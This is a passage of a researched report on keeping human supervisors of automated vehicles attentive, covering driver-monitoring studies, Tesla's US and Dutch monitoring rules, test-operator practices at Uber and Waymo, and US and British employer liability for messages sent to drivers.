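About four in five warnings would then be false. Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before warning the driver, but this also gives an inattentive driver more time to look away.

A camera also cannot detect whether a driver has understood the scene ahead. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it because they expected the car to respond. A system that tracked only their eyes would probably not have warned them.

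### How drivers adapt to the reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot relied on the steering-wheel sensor. If the driver ignored its reminders for long enough, Autopilot slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

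The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, nearly all of which stopped at the first, silent stage. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage alerts rose by 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Alerts that escalated further fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, as drivers learned how long they could ignore an alert before it escalated.

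Around the alerts, drivers were spending more time looking away from the road and doing other things, so the fall in escalated alerts does not necessarily mean that their attention improved. They usually silenced a reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee. The sensor also annoyed people who were following the rules, since in about half of the first-stage alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel.

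Lockouts affected some drivers less than their severity would suggest. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of a lockout. However, lockouts became rarer over the month, and the researchers concluded that strong safeguards can shape behavior. The drivers seem to have learned to touch the wheel in time, which was exactly what the car enforced.

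Mueller and colleagues analyzed only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they did not measure how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. For about a third of the first-stage alerts, they also had no usable record of where the driver was looking. But the rise in reminders has some independent support, because Strayer, Tsogtbaatar and colleagues followed drivers for six to eight weeks and also found that the cars issued warnings more often with prolonged use.

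### Different settings in the United States and the Netherlands

Carmakers can make driver monitoring stricter or looser by updating a car's software. Tesla now relies mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers using its Full Self-Driving software, which is still partial automation. By November 2026, Tesla was changing its monitoring rules in opposite directions in the United States and the Netherlands.

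Tesla drivers in the United States have not had to keep their hands on the wheel at any speed since the company switched to camera monitoring in 2024, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which cites the website Electrek. Tesla has also relaxed its reminders to American drivers. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," Digital Trends reported. Nearly every state bans texting while driving. NHTSA later asked Tesla to explain Musk's statement as part of an investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

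The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had already required the system to signal to inattentive drivers and, if they persisted, to block its use temporarily. On November 16, 2026, it approved stricter rules, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. The system now has to:

- warn inattentive drivers earlier;
- record a full violation if the driver is inattentive while the car carries out a maneuver;
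- require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (81 mph), where such speeds are legal.

IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reported that ten other European countries had accepted the Dutch approval, but that Tesla could decide when to send the update to cars. RDW tested the changes on a track and on public roads and found no unwanted effects, but this doesn't show that drivers pay more attention. Mueller's volunteers adapted to their reminders over several weeks, so researchers would need to follow drivers for at least that long to see what the new rules change.

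Treating maneuvers more strictly makes sense for test operators too. A two-second glance away from the road is more dangerous while the car is turning across traffic than while it waits in a line of stopped cars, but a fixed time limit would be the same in both situations.

### The Fairfield crash

Late on October 13, 2026, dashboard cameras recorded a Tesla hitting a parked patrol car with two officers inside on a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. The officers were investigating an earlier fatal crash, and the California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones. The Tesla was traveling at freeway speed and seriously injured both officers, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

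The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on. The Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The car's data logs could settle whether the software was driving. They might also show whether the camera detected that the driver was asleep and what warnings he received.

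If the driver's account is accurate, the software failed to respond to a marked closure and the monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car in time. The camera may not have been working properly, since Tesla's manual says that poor lighting, sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes can prevent it from monitoring the driver. If the system was off, he fell asleep while driving, and the crash provides no evidence about driver monitoring. He may be telling the truth, but he also has a reason to blame the car.

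The Highway Patrol said that drivers remain responsible for operating their vehicles safely whatever technology they use. This duty applies whether or not the system was on, so the statement doesn't establish what the car did.

One crash also cannot show how often monitoring fails. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers, which suggests that the Fairfield crash would not be an isolated case if the driver's account is true. But the videos do not give a failure rate, because nobody films the drivers whom a warning wakes up.

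### Private owners and paid operators

The field studies show changes that a 40-minute experiment would miss. Drivers in groups A and B seemed careful during their first two weeks with Pilot Assist, and Mueller's volunteers took several weeks to learn the timing of their reminders. A company that assesses new test operators only in their first week may therefore see them at their most attentive.

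Private drivers differ from test operators, however. They can switch the automation off when they don't trust it, and the Volvo volunteers averaged only 13 minutes of highway driving per trip. An operator has to supervise the software for much of a shift, but is also trained and paid to watch, so the Volvo study's percentages are a poor estimate of how often operators are distracted.

Private drivers can usually leave a message until they arrive, because no employer is waiting for an answer. The truck drivers in Olson's study were paid to drive and used their employers' dispatching devices, which makes them more like test operators in this respect. But they were steering the trucks, which gave them a reason to look up that a test operator reading the same message would not have.

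## Company rules, permit conditions and operators' accounts of the job

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed nine months later, in December 2018, with new rules for its operators and much less for them to supervise. Regulators and other companies have also written rules, mostly about fatigue, training and personal phone use. Operators say that what the company wants is not always the safe choice.

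### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber went back to two people in each car and called them both mission specialists. The specialist in the driver's seat watched the road and took over when necessary, while the one in the passenger seat made notes on the tablet and watched the road as a backup. Both completed at least 30 hours of training, which covered distracted driving and how to communicate with each other while the software was driving.

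Each car also had a new camera system from Nauto. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching. The system was an improvement on the old video checks, which usually followed a complaint.

Like any monitor that allows short glances, the new system could miss a quick look at a text. The supervisor who received the system's report of a glance might also have sent the message that caused it. Uber could have compared the times of its messages and the reports to learn how often its messages distracted operators, but the NTSB does not mention such a comparison.

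The phone ban became a separate document that each specialist had to acknowledge, and trainers repeated it in later courses. The acknowledgment makes it harder for operators to claim they didn't know the rule, but it does little to help those whose supervisors expect quick replies. Uber had also banned phone use before the crash, but Vasquez's lawyers alleged that it still required operators to follow Slack.

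Uber had previously allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half. It now limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two people could still cover an eight-hour shift by swapping seats.

Two hours is a long time to supervise software, however, given that detection in the 40-minute vigilance experiments was already worse after the first ten minutes. Uber's new route probably made it harder to stay attentive, because it was a one-mile loop near the company's Pittsburgh headquarters with a top speed of 25 mph. An operator could complete up to 50 laps before the compulsory break.

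The low speed made mistakes less dangerous. A car braking from 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph.

Uber also made the car less dependent on its operator. It left Volvo's emergency braking on while its own software was driving, removed the one-second delay before its software could brake hard, and let the software brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a version of the software from September 2018, the car recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking early enough to avoid her.

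That was the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied closely, so the result is weak evidence about other hazards. Still, these changes may have done more for safety than the phone policy, because automatic braking works even while the operator is looking down.

The NTSB concluded that adding a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" Uber's poor oversight. That caution was reasonable because Uber had cut its public testing to a single loop while making its rules much stricter. Its experience therefore could not show whether operators in a large fleet would follow the rules.

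### Waymo's fatigue program

In 2012 and 2013, Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, let employees from outside the project use and supervise an early system on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew that the car was filming them. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that some used personal devices extensively and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at least once.

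Longer drives were worse. Incautious behavior occurred in 66 percent of sessions over 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of sessions under 15 minutes. Some of this gap simply reflects the fact that a longer drive gives people more time to do something careless. Suppose, for illustration, that the short sessions averaged ten minutes and that the risk per minute never changed. A one-hour session would then include incautious behavior

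1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50 percent of the time.

The figures therefore do not show that people became six times as careless after half an hour, although Favaro and colleagues report that such behavior became more frequent as sessions went on. The trial is one reason Waymo gave up on systems that need a driver's supervision and decided to develop Level 4 automation.

Waymo still needs operators for testing, and calls them autonomous specialists. Its fatigue program has 20 countermeasures under five headings:

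- continued education;
- awareness and reporting;
- real-time vigilance assessment;
- supplemental engagement;
- adaptive scheduling.

The tools Favaro and colleagues name include driver monitoring, periodic fatigue surveys, observer ratings of drowsiness and an interactive mental task in the car. Waymo therefore seems to accept that some extra activity can help an operator stay alert.

The program mostly addresses inattention that operators do not choose, such as drowsiness. Favaro and colleagues distinguish insufficient attention, which includes sleepiness, from misdirected attention, and caution that different kinds of inattention need different remedies. An operator who reads a text from a dispatcher may be wide awake, so a fatigue survey or a better shift pattern would not prevent the operator from looking away from the road.

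Managing fatigue may still reduce phone use indirectly. Favaro and colleagues point out that drowsy drivers look for something stimulating to do, which can distract them. An operator who is less bored has less reason to pick up a phone, but may still feel obliged to answer their manager.

SAE's industry guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads, J3018, assume that a person in the car supervises the test. According to the NTSB, the 2015 edition gives moderately detailed guidance on training and overseeing operators, moving gradually to harder routes, and when and how an operator should switch the system off. It does not set performance criteria or test procedures.

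The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium advises that operators should have no other duties while the system is driving. A supervisor who texts a lone operator and expects an answer is asking the operator to go against that advice. For early testing, the consortium recommends a second person, who could deal with the message instead.

### What permits require

During Uber's testing in Tempe, the state of Arizona required very little of companies that kept an operator in the car. An executive order issued less than three weeks before the crash required companies testing without anyone inside to give the state a written statement about the vehicle's safety and compliance. Companies with an operator aboard were exempt, so Uber did not submit a statement. The order relied on the operator as the safeguard but set no specific requirements for keeping that person attentive.

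California's rules were stricter. By 2019 the state required companies to obtain a permit, train their operators, test under controlled conditions first, and report crashes and disengagements. The operator had to be in physical control of the car or actively monitoring it. Pennsylvania published testing guidance four months after the crash, and members of the task force behind it told the NTSB that Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced them.

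The NTSB (2019) then asked Arizona to require a testing application that included a plan for managing "operator inattentiveness", and to have experts evaluate the application before it granted a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which had been voluntary, and to check whether the companies' plans included adequate monitoring of operators.

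These were recommendations, and the NTSB could only ask for a reply within 90 days. But they addressed a real gap, since 62 developers had permits to test in California at the time, while only 16 companies nationwide had submitted a self-assessment to NHTSA. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but reviewing a company's plan before testing gives a state a chance to object before anyone is hurt.

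California revised its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called them the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must test with an operator in the car before they can test without one, and must complete a minimum mileage, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The DMV can revoke a permit if testing poses an unreasonable risk.

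The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the road and supervise the vehicle. The driver must be able to take physical control at any time and to take over driving "immediately" when the system fails or reaches its limits. An operator who is reading a text is not monitoring the road, so the definition conflicts with any expectation that a lone operator will read messages while the vehicle is moving, whoever sends them.

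The rules also describe a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For tests with an operator aboard, it includes the interactions between people and the vehicle that affect safety, and the company's system for managing risks. A company could explain how it keeps operators attentive in either part, although neither description mentions inattention.

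Another element, on remote operations, requires companies to describe what data they exchange with remote assistants, how long the exchange takes and how they train the staff. The California DMV counts dispatching as a form of remote operations support, but applies this element only to driverless testing and commercial deployment. A company testing with an operator aboard therefore doesn't have to describe its communications with the car under this element, even though a badly timed message can do more harm when someone in the car is supposed to be watching the road.

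### What operators in China told researchers

The most detailed account of the job from operators themselves comes from China. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 operators for about an hour each between March and July 2022. The operators, two of them women, had worked for eight companies, and nine had left the job. The researchers recruited them through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, so the proportions below may not hold for Chinese operators in general.

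Twenty-four of the 26 operators said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few said their attention faded, and some said it improved over a long drive. This seems to contradict the vigilance experiments. Chu and colleagues suggest the difference may be because the operators worked on busy city streets, took regular breaks, usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, and could be hurt if the car crashed. They also acknowledge that operators might not want to admit neglecting their duties.

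The operator interviews and the vigilance experiments may conflict less than they appear to. Volunteers in the experiments also found the work demanding but still missed hazards. People can feel they are concentrating hard while they get worse at detecting hazards, and interviews cannot measure detection. Operators' accounts are more reliable on how tiring the work is, and one operator described being very tired at the end of the day.

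Some operators worked alone, while others had one or more engineers in the car. Depending on the company, operators might also record data, help with debugging or maintain hardware. One said that an engineer who was too busy to do everything had taught him some code so he could help adjust the program. He did not say whether the car was moving at the time. Still, his account shows that a second person does not automatically reduce the operator's workload, because the engineer may want help with a separate job.

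The companies also influenced when operators took over. One operator's company wanted staff to intervene more slowly, because an early takeover prevents it from seeing what the software would have done next. Another operator's manager told staff to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Operators mostly followed such guidance when the situation seemed safe and ignored it in an emergency. One said he could not think about the company's requirements when he felt in danger.

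This pattern is worrying when applied to messages, because an operator is most likely to do what the company wants when the road looks calm, which is also when reading a message seems harmless. If the software has missed a hazard while the operator is looking at a screen, the road will still seem calm to them, and their instinct to put safety first will not help until they notice the danger.

Operators also described learning about software changes in ways that put them at risk. Engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what was new in a version, and one operator said the engineers did not know when the car might malfunction. During a remote debugging session, an engineer told another operator that a problem was fixed. It wasn't, and the car almost hit an obstacle. Companies should give operators this information before the drive, when they have time to read it properly and ask questions.

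Most of the operators thought they carried too much of the blame, and two-thirds said their company's system for assigning responsibility was unfair. When the software broke a traffic law, the operator received the penalty points. One operator said the company paid some compensation for a citation but could not restore the points. Under California's 2026 rules, by contrast, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for an alleged violation in autonomous mode.

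One operator said his company might reduce an operator's responsibility for a crash that happened while the software was driving, but not if the operator had been distracted, asleep, drinking water or using a phone. As he described it, the rule made no exception for phone checks that the company had requested. Another operator thought that operators could not win, because they became involved in the accident if they took over and had failed to do their job if they did not.

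The interviews are useful evidence of how these operators experienced the pressure, but weaker evidence of the companies' rules, because the researchers did not check the operators' accounts against company documents. The operators described phone use as a failing of their own, and work messages do not appear in the results, so the study does not show how often Chinese companies message operators on the road.

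### Injuries from hard braking

The cars can also injure the operators who supervise them. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. Richman (2026) wrote in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that test operators for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The contractor Transdev alone reported 11 injuries among Waymo's operators in 2025, mostly from hard braking, according to Mogg.

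One operator missed 175 days of work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. In another case, a Waymo car unexpectedly backed up and its fast-turning steering wheel caught the operator's hand. Zoox operators told TechCrunch that the company's test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the software had detected something that wasn't there. One operator said the whole system sometimes shut down and made the car brake abruptly, even at high speed.

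These figures don't give an injury rate, because they include neither the number of operators nor the miles they covered. They also don't show whether the operators were attentive. But the injuries do show a tradeoff in the design of test cars. A car that brakes at once protects pedestrians better, but each false alarm can injure the people inside. Uber's old braking delay was meant to avoid false alarms.

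Companies should also consider these injuries when they set up the job. An operator who keeps their hands close to the wheel can take over faster, but the wheel may strike their hands if it turns suddenly. Anyone looking down at a screen, whether a test operator or a second operator reading messages, has less chance to brace for hard braking. Putting two people in every car also exposes twice as many people to each false alarm.

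### A rule that keeps messages away from the operator

Most of the measures above try to make the operator resist distraction. An employer can also control the messages. A workable rule would have three parts:

1. No text, notification or ringing call from the employer reaches the test operator until the car is in park with the automated driving system off.
2. Anything that cannot wait goes to the second operator, who decides when to mention it.
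3. Nobody counts the time before the car is parked as a delay in replying.

The first part refers to parking so that it also rules out reading at red lights. The third part matters because an operator who expects a reprimand for replying late has a reason to get around the other two. The supervisor's screen could show that the operator is driving, so that the supervisor doesn't mistake a late reply for neglect.

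The table applies the rule to four messages that an office might plausibly send.

| Message | Two people in the car | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's schedule | Waits until the car is parked | Waits until the car is parked |
| A change of route | Second operator reads it and gives directions | Waits for the next stop |
| A question about an earlier hard stop | Second operator answers from notes, or it waits | Waits for the next stop |
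| An order to stop using faulty software | Second operator passes it on at once | Office says by radio: take control and park |

The last message is the strongest argument for keeping a way to reach a lone operator. If engineers discover a dangerous fault in a new software version, waiting for a scheduled break could lead to the crash that the rule is meant to prevent. A short, fixed spoken instruction avoids this delay without making the operator read anything. The office can explain once the car has stopped. It would have to reserve this channel for emergencies, or supervisors would start using it for ordinary questions.

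Suppose a lone operator reads messages only when stopped, takes a compulsory break every two hours, and receives messages at random times. Messages then wait an hour on average and up to two hours at most. If the operator also parks after every half hour of driving, the average wait falls to 15 minutes. Stopping for five minutes each time takes up about 14 percent of the shift, but it also gives the operator a rest.

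Most office questions can probably wait 15 minutes. The delay is a bigger problem for an engineer who wants to change something and see the result on the next lap. A company that needs to work that quickly has a good reason to put the engineer in the passenger seat, provided the engineer does not ask the operator for help while the car is moving.

The benefit depends on how many messages the operator would otherwise read. A dozen five-second looks in an hour add up to one minute, in which a car traveling at 45 mph covers about three-quarters of a mile with nobody watching the road.

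**The cost of a second operator.** A second person doubles the staff needed for each hour of testing. Uber's figures for Tempe give some idea of what this means in practice. It had 254 operators and 40 test cars there at the time of the crash. Assume, for illustration, that each operator worked five eight-hour shifts a week and that the company wanted two people in every car for two shifts a day, seven days a week:

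- shifts available: 254 × 5 = 1,270 a week;
- shifts needed: 2 people × 40 cars × 14 shifts = 1,120 a week.

That leaves about 12 percent of the shifts for vacation, illness and training, which is tight but plausible. The same schedule needs only 560 shifts with one person per car, so Uber had a strong financial reason to remove the second operator. But it seems to have had enough people to run a substantial two-person program in Tempe.

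Adding a second operator has drawbacks besides the expense. Each person may watch less carefully because the other is there, and a talkative colleague can distract the operator as well as help. The second operator also cannot be a full backup while reading a message. Uber's arrangement in 2018 had this weakness, since the person in the passenger seat was supposed to both watch the road and make notes. Having two operators is still much safer than giving both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, because one of them keeps watching the road.

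A company that cannot afford two people can still adopt the first and third parts of the rule and the emergency radio instruction. These require little more than some delay and a change to the messaging software. The case for a second operator is strongest with new software or unfamiliar routes, when urgent messages are more likely and the operator is busiest.

The rule has to cover every app and phone, which is harder when a contractor is involved. Waymo writes the fatigue program but Transdev employs the operators, so both companies may have reasons to contact the person in the car. If the rule bound only one of them, the operator would still face the same conflict. Both companies should use a single channel that holds messages, and operators should keep their personal phones switched off and out of reach.

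The companies could check whether people followed the rule by comparing each message's delivery time with the car's record of when it was parked. This would be easier than judging from video what an operator was looking at, and it would identify supervisors who sent messages at the wrong time as well as operators who read them.

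## When an employer is legally responsible for messages sent to drivers

If a test car hits a pedestrian while its operator is reading a message from work, the pedestrian can seek compensation from the employer on two grounds. The first is vicarious liability, which makes the employer responsible for the operator's carelessness even if the employer was not careless. The second is direct negligence, which covers the employer's own carelessness, such as sending the message or punishing slow replies. Regulators can also penalize an employer for how it communicates with drivers, even if nobody has been hurt.

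### Vicarious liability and direct negligence

To establish vicarious liability, the injured person has to show that the employee was careless and was acting in the course of the job. The company then has to pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well.

A written phone ban is a poor defense because, under the traditional American rule, an act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer forbade it. A delivery driver who speeds against orders is still making deliveries, and a test operator who looks at a phone during a shift is still supervising the car, though badly. Even an operator who watches a show is still in charge of a car on the company's route, which weakens the argument the employer could make that the operator has abandoned the job. For vicarious liability, it may matter little whether Rafaela Vasquez was watching a show or reading Slack in Tempe.

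A phone ban matters a great deal in a direct negligence claim. *Kubert v. Best* (2013), a New Jersey appeal about text messages, lists four things the injured person must prove: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach was a proximate cause of the injury, and they suffered actual harm. An employer that sent no messages and enforced its phone ban can argue that it took reasonable care. If managers reprimanded operators for slow replies, the ban can hurt the employer, because it shows that the company encouraged phone use despite knowing it was dangerous.

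If an injured person can already make the employer pay for the operator's mistake, proving that the employer also made one may add little. But a claim against the company that sent the message becomes important if the operator works for a contractor. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $2 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the operator and 40 percent to the company developing the car, whose dispatcher sent the message. If each side pays only its own share, the contractor pays $1.2 million for the operator's fault and the developer pays $800,000. Without a claim based on the message, the developer might pay nothing, unless it controlled the operator's work closely enough for a court to treat it as an employer too.

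Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, also tend to depend on what the company itself did. The employer may therefore prefer to accept vicarious liability and keep its own conduct out of the trial. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that an employer who admits vicarious liability for a driver's negligence can block claims that it was negligent in hiring the driver or entrusting them with the vehicle. That holding less clearly blocks a claim that the employer distracted the driver, since that is a separate careless act and not just a poor choice of driver.

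Employers can also be found liable when the driver obeyed both the law and company policy. In 2012, a Texas jury awarded about $21 million to a woman hit by a Coca-Cola employee who was talking on a hands-free headset, which the company allowed. Her lawyers argued that Coca-Cola knew such calls were dangerous but had not told its drivers. The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that replacing texts with calls does not necessarily remove an employer's liability.

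### Workplace safety law

In October 2010, the head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), David Michaels, described three ways in which an employer breaks federal workplace safety law. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, a company is in violation if it:

- requires texting while driving, by policy or practice;
- creates incentives that encourage or condone it;
- structures work so that texting is "a practical necessity" for doing the job.

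The law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that they may break the law even if they don't formally require drivers to use their phones. A bonus for quick replies could count as an incentive to text while driving, and a reply deadline that leaves no time to park could make texting a practical necessity.

OSHA has no standard on texting, so it would have to rely on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep work free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm to employees. The clause suits test cars fairly well because it does not depend on whether an operator is "driving" while the software steers. Since the Tempe crash, a testing company would also struggle to argue that its industry did not recognize the hazard.

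The clause protects employees, however, and a pedestrian cannot use it to claim damages. The maximum penalty for a willful violation was $132,598 in 2019, a small sum for a company running a test fleet. OSHA also has to find out about the practice. In its brochure for employers, *Distracted Driving*, OSHA promised to investigate credible complaints and issue citations where necessary, but an operator who fears losing the job over a slow reply may also be afraid to complain.

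OSHA has rarely used this power. When the NTSB investigated a crash in Mountain View, California, it reviewed OSHA's enforcement statistics and found only a few cases in which OSHA had cited employers under the general duty clause for failing to develop and enforce effective policies on distracted driving (*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, 2020).

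### The federal rule for trucks

Truck operators have a clearer rule. In *Limiting the Use of Wireless Communication Devices* (2010), FMCSA, the federal truck-safety regulator, prohibited texting by drivers of commercial motor vehicles in interstate commerce. The rule also covers employers. Under *Prohibition against texting*, section 392.80 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, no motor carrier "shall allow or require its drivers to engage in texting while driving."

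The word "allow" covers an employer that tolerates texting without asking for it. A carrier whose dispatchers routinely get written replies from moving trucks would have trouble arguing that it did not allow them, even if its manual bans texting. The fact sheet *Overview and Background*, archived in 2016, listed maximum penalties of $2,750 for a driver and $11,000 for an employer.

Driving includes waiting at a red light or in traffic with the motor running, but not stopping at the side of the road or off it in a place where the vehicle can safely remain. Texting means typing or reading text on an electronic device.

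Dispatching devices have no general exemption from the texting ban. As the compliance firm J. J. Keller summarizes the definition, texting does not include using a dispatching device or fleet management system "for a purpose that is not otherwise prohibited." Reading a navigation display is also allowed, so a driver may look at new directions when a dispatcher changes the route in the navigation system. But a driver who reads the same change as a typed message while the vehicle is moving is texting, even on equipment that the carrier installed.

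A companion rule, *Using a hand-held mobile telephone*, also forbids carriers to allow or require drivers to use handheld phones. Both rules permit hands-free calls, so a carrier can still call its drivers.

Most robotaxi tests probably fall outside these rules because the vehicles don't meet the federal definition of a commercial motor vehicle. Such a vehicle must be used in interstate commerce and generally must weigh, or be rated to weigh, at least 10,001 pounds. Lighter vehicles count if they carry more than eight people for pay, including the driver, or more than 15 without pay, or if they carry enough hazardous material to require warning placards. An SUV like Uber's Volvo with one operator inside meets none of these criteria. An automated freight truck usually meets the definition, and a large shuttle might.

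The difference makes little sense as a matter of attention, because reading a dispatcher's text takes an operator's eyes off the road in a car just as it does in a truck. State laws partly fill the gap. According to the NTSB's *Distracted Driving* page, updated in March 2026, 49 states and the District of Columbia restrict texting by all drivers. But these laws mainly target the driver, so an employer that texts the operator of a light car may face no equivalent of the federal rule for carriers.

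### Causing or permitting phone use in Britain

In Britain, regulation 110 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 applies to employers of car drivers as well as truck drivers. It is a criminal offense to drive while using a hand-held phone or similar device, or to "cause or permit" another person to do so. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

"Cause" and "permit" cover different conduct by employers. In *McLeod v Buchanan* (1940), a case about uninsured driving, the House of Lords treated causing as involving an order or some authority from one person to another, whereas permission could be looser and a court could infer it from the circumstances. By the same reasoning, a supervisor may cause phone use by telling an operator to answer immediately, knowing that the car is moving, while a manager who knows that operators answer in moving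 cars may permit it by doing nothing.

Since March 2022, the British ban has covered nearly any use of a handheld phone, including checking a notification. It does not cover two-way radios or tablets fixed to the dashboard. An employer could therefore avoid this offense by sending its messages to a mounted screen instead of a phone, but the driver would still have to look at the screen and could still face prosecution for careless or dangerous driving.

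### When a sender owes a duty to other road users

The dispatcher who sends a message may also be careless, separately from the operator who reads it. The employer can be vicariously liable for the dispatcher's carelessness, but only if someone far from the road owes a duty to the people on it. The court considered whether such a duty exists in *Kubert v. Best*.

On September 21, 2009, 18-year-old Kyle Best was driving home from work in New Jersey when his pickup truck crossed the center line and hit David and Linda Kubert, who were riding a motorcycle. The Kuberts each lost their left leg. Best and his 17-year-old friend Shannon Colonna had texted each other 62 times that day. He received a text from her at 5:48:23 p.m. and replied 35 seconds later. He called 911 17 seconds after that, so the crash must have happened almost as soon as he sent the reply.

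The Kuberts settled with Best and also sued Colonna. The trial judge ruled that Colonna had no duty to avoid texting Best, even if she knew he was driving. The appeal court disagreed about the duty but still dismissed the claim. Ashrafi, writing for the majority, held that a sender has a duty to other road users when the sender knows, or has special reason to know, that the recipient is likely to read the message while driving.

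Knowing that the recipient is driving is not enough to make a sender liable, because a sender can normally assume that a driver will obey the law and read the message later. The Kuberts could not show that Colonna knew Best would read her text while driving. Nobody produced the messages, and Colonna testified that she did not remember what they said.

The majority compared the sender to a passenger. A passenger is careless if they suddenly hold a sheet of paper in front of the driver's face, or urge the driver to look at something knowing that this will distract the driver. In a concurring opinion, Judge Espinosa agreed that Colonna should win but saw no need for a new duty. She objected that a remote sender cannot see the traffic and has even less control over the driver than a passenger.

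Her objection is much weaker for a test fleet. A supervisor has authority over the operator, may see the car's position and speed on a screen, and may know that the operator is alone. In discussing passengers, the majority gave employer and employee as an example of a relationship in which one person can control another's driving and may be liable for failing to do so. Active encouragement is another ground for liability. The majority thought that a text calling for a response does not by itself encourage the driver to answer at the wheel, but a reprimand for not answering sooner might.

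Employers also keep better records than teenagers, which can make it easier to prove what the sender of a message knew. Suppose a company's records show that a supervisor sent 30 messages to moving cars in a month and received 27 answers within a minute, before the cars had stopped. The supervisor could hardly claim to have assumed that operators would wait until they parked. *Don't Whisper Down the Lane*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the difficulty of proving the sender's knowledge will make the new liability moot in practice, which may be right for messages between friends.

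Other courts have disagreed about whether to adopt the duty. In *Gallatin v. Gargiulo* (2016), a Pennsylvania trial judge drew on the New Jersey decision and let a claim proceed against people accused of texting a driver before she hit a motorcyclist, but did not find them liable. In *Vega v. Crane* (2017), a New York trial court refused to impose the duty on someone who had texted a driver. Both are trial court rulings, so neither binds courts in other states.

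In a law journal note on *Kubert*, Keltner argues that the duty to avoid texting should fall on the driver alone. That is reasonable for messages between friends, which a driver can ignore with little consequence, but less convincing when the sender can fire the driver for not answering.

A related line of cases protects device makers. In *Durkee v. C. H. Robinson Worldwide*, people injured when a truck hit their car from behind sued the manufacturer of a text-messaging device installed in the truck, because the driver could view it while driving. A federal court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that the driver had the duty to avoid distraction, and that a contrary rule would expose makers of radios and navigation systems to similar lawsuits. This reasoning helps the company that built an operator's tablet much more than it helps an employer, because the employer chooses what to send to the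 tablet and when.

The NTSB's July 2025 *Safety Alert to U.S. Drivers* went further than the New Jersey court, telling people not to call or text anyone they know is driving, even if they don't expect an immediate answer. The alert creates no legal duty, but employers that follow it will rarely have to argue about what their dispatchers knew.

### The Mountain View crash

Five days after the Tempe crash, an Apple employee died on his way to work in Mountain View. The case involved no work message, and a legal claim against the employer would have been weak, although the case is often cited as an example of an employer failing to control phone use.

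The 38-year-old driver was commuting in his own Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. As the car approached a left exit on the freeway, Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the exit and the main road. About four seconds before impact, the car no longer had a vehicle to follow and began to speed up. The driver did not brake or steer, and the car hit a crash cushion at 71 mph.

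Apple had issued the driver two phones, one for business and one for personal use. A game was open on the business phone, and its data use was consistent with play, but the records could not show whether he was holding the phone in the last seconds. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation and, most likely, distraction by the game. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention had contributed to the crash, and that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had destroyed 11 days earlier.

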